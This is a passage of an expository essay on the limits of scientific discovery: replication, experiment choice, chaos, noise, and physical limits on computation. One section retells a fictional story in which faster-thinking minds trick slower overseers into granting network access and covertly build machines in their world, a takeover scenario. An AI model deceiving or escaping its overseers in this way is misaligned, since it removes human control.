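Stanford concentrates on nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that parents' bodies produce the material that shapes their children, and according to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each developed later theories, also overlooked possibilities.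 In an even better-known case from physics, the evidence available in 1800 supported Einstein's theory of gravity, which no one had yet conceived, at least as well as it supported Newton's.

Suppose a scientist gives theory A a probability of 90 per cent and theory B 10 per cent, which assumes that one of the two is true. If there is a one-half chance that the truth is something nobody has proposed, A should get 45 per cent. It is hard to say how that one half should change as data arrive. The multiplication rule requires a figure for how well the unknown theory would have predicted the data, and nobody can calculate that without first thinking of the theory.

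Scientific realists, who believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, have several replies. Newton's equations are still an excellent approximation to Einstein's, so the overlooked alternative did not overturn everything. Mature theories have made many more successful predictions than Darwin's theory of heredity, which made few. Most of Stanford's examples are also of individuals who overlooked alternatives, whereas modern science has millions of researchers looking for them. Ludwig Fahrbach argues in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and that the most successful theories have been stable throughout that time.

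Stanford argued in *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2015) that modern institutions may have made science more conservative. A gentleman scientist like Darwin could pursue any idea he liked, while today's researchers have to persuade a committee of established experts before they can begin.

Realists and Stanford disagree about whether current theories are true. The question of a ceiling doesn't depend on settling that, because both sides accept that scientists took a long time to think of some theories, and a better theorist would have thought of them sooner. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since Einstein, for example, needed mathematics that nobody had in 1800. But heredity is a case where scientists could have avoided it. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic laws using only peas, a garden and simple arithmetic, and published them in 1866, two years before Darwin's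 theory of heredity appeared. Hardly any scientists took notice until 1900, because institutions failed to bring his work to the people who needed it.

### Which experiments scientists choose

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015) is the most direct attempt to compare scientists' choices of topic with better ones. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues treated biochemistry as a network in which each point is a molecule and each line joins two molecules that scientists have linked in a publication, such as a drug and the protein it binds to. They built the network from biomedical papers published from 1976 to 2010. They described a strategy for choosing topics by five parameters, including how strongly researchers prefer molecules that already have many links (Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*). Each strategy's efficiency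 was the number of experiments it needed to find a given share of the links now known.

The researchers then ran thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the efficient strategies became riskier as a field matured, while real scientists became more cautious. Studying central molecules is useful early on, because many of their links are still undiscovered. Later, most of the easy links are known, and the best chances of finding new ones are between distant parts of the network. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery, since other teams would not have repeated them.

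A companion study by three of the same researchers found that papers repeating a known link were six times as common as papers making a new one, a ratio that had hardly changed in 25 years. Knowledge Lab, the Chicago research group behind both studies, says the riskier strategy has a higher expected reward for the scientist, but the difference is too small to make up for the risk.

Sensible people can produce this outcome. Suppose a safe project always yields two papers, while a risky one has a 30 per cent chance of yielding ten and otherwise yields none. A hundred risky projects would yield about 300 papers, and a hundred safe ones 200. But a young researcher who needs two papers to keep her job is certain to keep it with the safe project and has a 70 per cent chance of losing it with the risky one. Evans, one of the researchers, told Inside Science that a scientist whose funding is tied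 to a single project can hardly spread risk across several.

An important weakness of the simulation is that its target was the network scientists had found by 2010, so it can't count links that nobody has discovered. It also treats all links as equally valuable, though one that leads to a treatment for diabetes is worth more than one between two obscure compounds. Ball calls the measure rough and ready, and points out that explaining how a known drug works can be very useful without adding any link. Scientists' caution may also partly reflect good judgement about what matters. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) examined three decades of discoveries about baker's yeast and found that important subjects did tend to be studied earlier, but that researchers also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

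Other work supports this. *The clinical trials puzzle* fitted a model to how companies choose targets, the proteins that their drugs are meant to act on. The model matched the data only if companies favoured proteins that others had already tried. On average, 21 new targets entered testing each year, and a single protein was the target of 175 drugs, or 17 per cent of the total. Some of those proteins are surely popular because drugs against them work. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine facts into new discoveries faster if the facts started out close together in the network of citations. That closeness depends partly on who happened to read whose papers, which is a poor guide to how nature works.

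It is harder to say how scientists should choose instead. In the simulations of *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, even simple rules for planning the next experiment saved a lot of work compared with choosing at random. But in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2022) found that simulated scientists learned more about an unfamiliar world by picking experiments at random than by following their current theories. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) illustrates theory-led choice with research on charts, where a researcher might compare lengths with areas because an existing law of perception predicts a difference.

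The two results are compatible. In the first set of simulations, the planner knew all the variables and only had to find out which affected which. In the second, the theories could be wrong about what was worth looking at, and an experimenter guided by a bad theory keeps collecting data where that theory looks good. So planning helps when the right answer is among the possibilities being considered, but can do harm otherwise. This is Stanford's problem again. Neither study measured how real scientists compare with the best possible strategy.

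### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Earlier studies of revolutionary ideas found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at ordinary scientific progress instead.

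"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" exam​ines 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The study used the subject keywords, titles and abstracts of papers to define the small fields in which each scientist had recently worked, 3,076 in all, and compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had not died. Before the deaths, activity in the two groups of fields followed the same trend.

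After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent compared with the other fields, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9 per cent. The new papers were unusually influential. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 38 per cent among the most cited 1 per cent, but did not rise among the least cited quarter. Most of the additional authors came from outside the field and drew on work that the field had not been citing.

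The stars do not seem to have blocked outsiders deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been most eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders didn't want to challenge the star.

If a field gains important papers because a star scientist has died, useful ideas were available earlier and the institutions were not drawing them in. But these figures may overstate the net benefit to science, because the outsiders would presumably have written something else if the star had lived, and the study doesn't subtract the papers that their own fields lost. Citations also measure attention rather than truth, and the newcomers did not overturn what the field believed. The study covers only biomedical research, where small groups dominate,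 and includes a warning against applying its results to fields such as particle physics.

The same tendency to follow the leaders appears in how scientists communicate. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports on 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems. Groups consistently found better solutions when information spread less efficiently among their members, probably because everyone in a well-connected group soon copies the first good answer and stops exploring. Evans described a similar pattern on the podcast Big Brains. He had expected the researchers who rushed to work on Covid-19 to bring many different approaches, but nearly all followed the few paths open at the start.

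This is compatible with the advice to publish every failed experiment, because news of a failure leads other teams to try something else. Journals mostly publish successes, which draw teams to the same approach.

### How many published results hold up

Replication projects repeat published experiments to see whether they give the same result. The best known, by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original results, 97 per cent were statistically significant (chance alone would seldom produce anything so extreme), compared with 36 per cent of the repeats. In cancer biology, Errington and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but could complete only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers lacked necessary details. Effects in the completed repeats were typically 85 per cent smaller than in the originals.

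The newest large projects are no more encouraging. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) reported on attempts to replicate 47 experiments from the country's biomedical laboratories. Between 15 and 45 per cent succeeded, depending on the criterion. SCORE, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with about half. The typical effect in the replications was less than half its original size.

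The logic of testing doesn't cause these failures, since it already implies that one positive result should not settle the matter. Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses that a field tests is true, and that an experiment gives a positive result for 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16, which is four bits of evidence. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64 per cent. A second, independent positive result would raise the probability to about 97 per cent.

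Now suppose the researchers measure five different outcomes and report only whichever one works. The chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 to about 23 per cent, so a positive result provides at most about two bits of evidence, and the probability that the hypothesis is true is no more than about 33 per cent. The published paper looks the same as before because it omits the other four outcomes, so readers can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

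A replication rate of 100 per cent would not be ideal, because a field could achieve it by testing only what everyone already knew. A correct finding can also fail to replicate because the repeat study was too small or conditions had changed. The main waste is that readers give the doubtful half of the literature as much weight as the solid half.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings would replicate. Only about half of the findings replicated, but the market prices predicted the right outcome 73 per cent of the time. This supports Yudkowsky's argument better than many-worlds does, because the replications showed whether the predictions were right. Researchers had information about which claims were true before the replications were run, and the journals had no way of using it.

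Changing the rules of research can also make a large difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by an American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves less for a new treatment to add. But much of the drop probably occurred because researchers could no longer choose the main outcome after the trial, which would mean that the older rules had let many useless treatments look effective. Evans's group has found that claims are more likely to replicate when independent communities of researchers have studied them than when one closely connected community has.

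### Whether every inquirer must guess and test

Followers of Popper, including Deutsch, can reply that none of this changes the core of science, because any inquirer, however intelligent, has to rely on conjecture and criticism. Observations don't supply their own explanations, so inquirers have to guess them. On this view, there is no better method to discover, and a superintelligence would use the same one.

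The reply seems right about the outline of the first layer, and even AIXI fits it. But a description that fits every inquirer can't show that one of them is near the best. The patient person who tries every string of 1,000 digits is also guessing and testing. Natural selection does the same, in a sense, and it took hundreds of millions of years to produce an eye. Einstein differs from them in the quality of his guesses, which belongs to the second layer. The reply doesn't show that the second or third layer can't be improved. Even within the first, it leaves open whether criticism should rely only on the results of experiments or also on simplicity, as Yudkowsky thinks.

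The current scientific method could still have much room for improvement, even if science would absorb any better method as soon as it proved itself and so could never be surpassed. Science can also be very slow to absorb a better method. James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy aboard a ship in 1747 and found that oranges and lemons worked. The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795, and another century and a half passed before the streptomycin trial.

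## How far reasoning can replace evidence

The Royal Navy had Lind's evidence about scurvy for decades before acting on it. For many other questions the evidence doesn't exist yet, and even a far better mind with a far better method might have to wait for it. How long it would wait depends on how much people miss in the evidence they already have. Yudkowsky thinks they miss nearly all of it. His critics think most observations contain too little information for anyone to work out the laws of nature from them.

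### A message in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand has the talent of an Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change can be read as a 0 or a 1. The changes stop after a month and a half, having produced 4,194,304 digits. That is about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph.

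The digits form groups of 32, each similar to its neighbours, and the pattern almost repeats every 512 groups, so people realise that the message is a grid. Neighbouring groups are more alike along the rows than down the columns, which would be unusual in an ordinary picture. After years of work, people have two leading theories, one of which is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, the scientists show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

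Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which the objects have moved slightly. A third shows how their motion is changing, which forces a major revision of the theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. Much later, the humans work out how the aliens think, talk them into granting access to their computer network, and use it to build machines in the aliens' world. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens, who live far more slowly and never suspect anything.

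Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit, but thinks it is far above what people achieve. One binary digit can provide at most one bit of evidence on average, and none about anything it isn't correlated with. In Solomonoff induction, roughly 10,000 bits of evidence would make up for the length of a theory that takes 10,000 bits to write down, and the first grid has more than 400 times that many digits.

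However, a digit of data doesn't always provide a bit of evidence about the laws of physics, because most digits in a picture record where things happen to be, and many repeat what neighbouring digits already show. The story is also fiction, so Yudkowsky could decide in advance that the alien physics would be simple and that the pictures would reveal it. Still, the story makes it plausible that people could learn much more from a small amount of data if they spent ten years on each picture.

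### What Einstein did with old evidence

A second post by Yudkowsky, *Einstein's Speed* (2008), gives a real example. General relativity explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. By Yudkowsky's account, Einstein developed it with hardly any new measurements of gravity. He thought nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He also wanted to explain why the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. It explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't.

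Yudkowsky says that Einstein was still learning from evidence, in the form of the other laws of physics. Einstein saw what they had in common and inferred what a law of gravity should look like. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where nobody does this. Physicists there keep adding corrections to Newton's theory as their telescopes and clocks improve, until someone notices that one simple set of equations covers all the corrections. The physicists then insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone.

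Experiments mattered more in the real history than this account suggests. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso used an earlier version of the theory to calculate Mercury's drift. They got 18 arcseconds a century instead of about 43, and Einstein later gave this failure as one reason for abandoning that version. The equality of the two kinds of mass was also an experimental result, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed in 1889 to about one part in 20 million. Einstein needed much less evidence than the physicists on the imaginary Earth, but he relied on some very good measurements.

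Yudkowsky also warns that people remember the scientists who reached the truth first, often with the least evidence, and forget most of those whose armchair reasoning failed.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether earlier evidence was enough for a discovery. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system only what people knew before it. The system would then try to make the breakthrough. If it succeeded, the earlier evidence must have been sufficient, and scientists could in principle have made the discovery sooner. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either the evidence or the system might have been inadequate. The data would also need careful screening, since a single later idea left in it could reveal the answer.

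### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps still ranking Newton's theory higher. It adds that the superintelligence might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the first few video frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, and some patches disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A good reasoner could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that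 it is speeding up. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a webcam can't detect this attraction between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, so each accelerates at 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect his conclusion.) If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, about the width of ten atoms, while a pixel covers a millimetre in a picture that is a metre wide and 1,000 pixels across. A gentle breeze also pushes an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it.

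More footage would help only slowly, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. If each ten-second video located an apple to within a millimetre, it would take more than 500 billion videos to reduce the error to 1.3 nanometres. Even then, the apples might disturb the air so that it always pushed them slightly together, and averaging would not remove that error. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

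The footage would also fit simpler explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the reasoner has to suppose an unseen object some 10^25 times as massive as the apple. At the end, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

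One reply is that Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. An ideal reasoner would be, but only because Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives. On this reading, the reasoner would consider the theory without seeing the apple at all.

Others reply, correctly, that general relativity predicts almost the same fall as Newton's theory, so footage that supports one supports the other equally. For an apple falling on the Earth, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can record, so only their starting odds can separate them. Einstein's equations look simple in the right notation, but he had reasons to use that notation that three frames of an apple don't provide, including decades of experiments on light and electricity.

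The best reply is that everything else in the picture is evidence too. An apple has shadows, colours and reflections, and somebody had to build the camera. Perhaps very few possible laws of physics allow for apples, cameras and people. If so, the picture's existence is strong evidence about the laws. This would be true even of computer graphics, because somebody had to write the program. But to use this evidence, a reasoner would have to work out which laws lead to chemistry, life and cameras, and nobody knows whether any physically possible computer could do that.

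So the claim about the webcam is probably wrong for any reasoner that could exist, but people may still waste most of their evidence. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested, without doing any experiments, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. One group of papers described what fish oil does to the blood, another described what is wrong with the blood in Raynaud's, and hardly anyone had read both. A small trial published in 1989 supported the idea.

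### How noise limits learning

When the evidence is noisy, a reasoner may need an enormous amount of it. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 51 per cent chance of landing heads. A head multiplies the odds that it is biased by 0.51 ÷ 0.5, or 1.02, and a tail multiplies them by 0.98. Even if the coin is biased, tails are nearly as common as heads and cancel most of the evidence. The average is

0.51 × log₂(0.51 ÷ 0.5) + 0.49 × log₂(0.49 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.00029 bits per toss

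At this rate, ten bits of evidence take about 35,000 tosses. A thousand tosses provide about 0.29 bits on average, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. As with the two-headed coin, no reasoner can get more evidence from the list of results than a person with a calculator can.

A better experiment can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the bias comes from an uneven edge, and spinning the coin on a table instead of tossing it raises the chance of heads from 51 to 60 per cent, while a fair coin stays at 50. Each spin then provides about 0.029 bits, so ten bits take only about 340 spins. For small biases, the evidence per trial grows with the square of the bias, so making the bias ten times as large provides about a hundred times as much evidence per trial.

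Cavendish's apparatus did for gravity what spinning does for the coin. It made a tiny effect large compared with the noise.

Sometimes no better experiment is available. If a drug reduces the ten-year death rate from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent, a conventional trial needs about 300,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. A better understanding of the disease might identify the patients who benefit most, which would allow a smaller trial. But if the benefit is small for everyone, researchers still need the large trial to detect it.

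### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so more accurate measurements extend a forecast by surprisingly little. Suppose that errors double every two days. A thousand is about 2^10, so if measurements become a thousand times finer, the errors take ten more doublings, or 20 days, to reach their old size. In general:

extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

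Measurements a million times finer extend the forecast by only 40 days. A reasoner who knew the equations perfectly and could solve them instantly would face the same limit.

The weather may be even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed ten days, even with nearly perfect measurements. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

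*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. A 2019 study calculated that cutting the error in today's starting measurements by 90% would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations that assume a perfect model, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

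Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then forecasts further ahead from its own predictions. They started with the best available estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran a forecast and compared it with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting estimate had affected the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such estimates.

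They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error after ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and every forecast improved a great deal. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained after 33. If the two-week limit were absolute, no starting state should have allowed skill to last that long.

Nobody could use the method to make a real forecast, because it requires knowing the weather the forecast is meant to predict. It also adjusts millions of numbers for each forecast, so some of the improvement may come from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. The version of GraphCast they used also divides the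 world into squares of one degree, about 110 kilometres across at the equator, so it can't represent individual storm clouds, where errors are thought to grow fastest.

Their next paper makes the result look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting only the starting state. If changing either one works almost equally well, a good fit can't show which was wrong. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87 per cent, but they warn that so much freedom makes the model more likely to be fitting just one particular stretch of weather.

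Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. On a standard measure of the upper atmosphere, GraphCast's improvement from the new starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. Much of the earlier improvement therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit, and that they don't know where real skill ends and overfitting begins.

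Even if the two-week limit is wrong, a much longer forecast would need extraordinarily precise measurements. Vonich and Hakim found that when they ran GraphCast from two nearly identical starting states, the difference between the forecasts doubled about once a day. At that rate, a difference grows about a billionfold in 30 days. A better mind could improve the model, combine measurements more skilfully and choose where to place new instruments, but it couldn't work out the position of every gust of wind from measurements that lack that information.

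Chaos limits control less than it limits prediction. A driver can't calculate every bump in the road an hour ahead, but she can keep correcting the steering. Small pushes also have large effects in a chaotic system. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon. A direct route would have taken far more fuel.

### The returns on more intelligence

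Noise and chaos are two reasons why discovery might grow more slowly than intelligence. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes asking how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other things are scarce. He lists five factors that can limit the benefit: slow experiments and missing data, both of which Kelly also pointed out; systems too complex or chaotic to predict; the limits that laws, habits and the need for consent place on people; and the laws of physics.

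Amodei still expects that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that intelligence can find ways around most of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing better experiments. He also thinks valuable discoveries can go unused for decades, and one of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists first noticed in the 1980s. It took about 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. This delay supports his view, though scientists first had to learn how CRISPR worked, which required experiments.

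The same amount of progress has also been taking more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, compared the growth of technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years. If that continued, making every researcher ten times as productive would offset only about 43 years of decline.

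These figures don't show that science is close to a limit. Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages, but a doubling in 1971 added about 2,300 transistors to a chip, while one today adds tens of billions. The rising research effort is also consistent with problems getting harder for human minds in particular, in which case a better mind could achieve more.

### A bound on choosing ideas

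Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a formal bound on how much faster a better reasoner could make discoveries. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, models research as a series of tests. A fraction r of the available ideas would succeed if tested. With probability β (beta), which represents skill, a researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore

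β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose a researcher has a skill, β, of 0.2 and 5 per cent of the ideas are productive. The chance that a test succeeds is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. If each test takes a year, the researcher waits 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2, years on average for a success. A perfect selector succeeds every time, so it waits one year and is about 4.2 times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, the perfect selector is never more than 1 ÷ β, or 5, times as fast as the researcher.

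The result depends heavily on how skilled the researcher already is. The perfect selector is 20 times as fast as someone who picks at random. If the researcher's skill, β, is 0.001 and one idea in 1,000 is productive, the perfect selector is about 500 times as fast as the researcher. Nobody has measured β for real scientists, so the formula can't show that they are close to the best possible.

Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries depended on earlier ones. When nine in ten ideas were worthless, a researcher with a skill of 0.9 finished up to 8.9 times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1. When the simulation added no worthless ideas, the advantage fell to 1.8. Skill helps a researcher avoid unnecessary tests but doesn't speed up the necessary ones, so even a perfect selector took about 95 times as long when each test was 100 times slower.

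The formula assumes that both researchers choose from the same pool of ideas. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an undiscovered planet caused the drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it for decades. Others proposed a ring of dust or a small change to Newton's law. A researcher who selected perfectly among these ideas would have tested them faster but still failed, because the right one was not among them. Someone who could think of curved spacetime would have had an advantage that the formula doesn't measure. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and how researchers build new ideas from earlier results.

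It also assumes that testing takes the same amount of work, whoever designs the tests. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated and nobody has any idea which. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A cleverer tester mixes a drop from each of half the bottles, tests the mixture to learn which half contains the bad one, and repeats the process with that half, which takes ten tests in all. Neither tester can pick the bad bottle in advance, so both have a β of zero and the same speed under the formula, but the second is about 50 times as fast. Spinning the coin instead of tossing it gave an even larger improvement.

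In another respect the bound is too generous, because it assumes a perfect selector that knows which ideas will work before testing them. A reasoner who knew that wouldn't need the tests. As Luuk points out, anyone with incomplete knowledge must do worse than the perfect selector.

Quicker tests can also give the wrong answer. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Checking whether a drug steadied the heartbeat was much quicker than waiting to see who survived, and the drugs passed that test. But results from a large trial, published in 1989, showed that patients taking one of two such drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

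## Physical and computational limits on any thinker

Thinking takes energy, space and time, even for a mind that has all the evidence it needs. Physics limits how little of these any thinker can use, whether it is a brain, a computer or something not yet invented. Some problems also require so many steps that a computer working at those limits could never finish them. These constraints put a ceiling on how much thinking anything can do, but humans could be close to it or extremely far below it.

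### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two different starting states then lead to the same result, so the bit no longer shows which of them it was in. The basic laws of physics don't destroy information, so the difference must survive elsewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

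energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature (310 kelvins) this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Steps that can be undone have no such minimum. Replacing 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 + 6, but a computer that keeps the 3 along with the 8 can recover the 5. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps alone can carry out any computation. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but nobody has built a practical large reversible computer.

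Energy also limits the speed of computation. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ ÷ 2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used this result to argue that such a system can perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second. He calculated that an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second if all its mass were available as energy. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, about a quarter as high, but critics objected that he had misread the quantum relation between energy and time.

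The ultimate laptop would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter, storing about one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10^40 operations a second.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory while studying black holes. He told Plus Magazine that information needs something physical to hold it, such as paper or electronics, and that a region of limited size and energy has only so many distinguishable states. *Bekenstein bound* gives a maximum proportional to the region's radius times its energy. For a 1.4-kilogram brain in a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. The brain probably stores something like 10^15 bits, if it has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that hold a few bits each.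 But a notebook is also far below its own bound, so we can't judge how well either is designed from the size of the gap.

### What 20 watts could pay for

The brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit would allow that much power to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this with estimates of the computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does. The estimates are in floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, mainly from estimates of the signals passing through synapses, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* reached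 about 10^16 by multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second, but this counts synapse operations rather than arithmetic.

The number of bits erased per operation varies, so dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 doesn't show that a brain could do 7 million times as much on the same power. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get an 8-bit answer loses at least 8 bits, and an efficient digital circuit erases about 512 in doing it. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for only about 10^19 multiplications a second. A reversible computer, however, might erase almost nothing.

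It is also unclear how many erasures the brain makes. The figure of 10^15 is what a digital computer might need to match the brain's results, which the brain may reach by quite different steps. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge will need from the mortar in the old one. If every brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds, 100,000 bricks are enough, provided the old bridge is made of brick. The amount of mortar in a steel bridge wouldn't show how many bricks its replacement needs.

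The energy used by the brain's parts is better evidence. A typical nerve impulse in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Much of that energy goes into sending the signal some distance to many other cells, which Landauer's formula doesn't include. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that, once the energy for signalling is counted, the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its layout. His argument does not settle whether another layout could do the same thinking with shorter wires or fewer signals.

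Computer chips could also become more energy-efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, says today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is right, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^13, five times as many. The note assumes that each operation erases ten bits and puts the limit for ordinary, irreversible computing at 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, although it expects only a 200-fold improvement from the present type of chip. A computer at the limit would be about 600,000 times as efficient as the brain and 3 million times as efficient as today's chips. A machine can also use more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much as five million brains.

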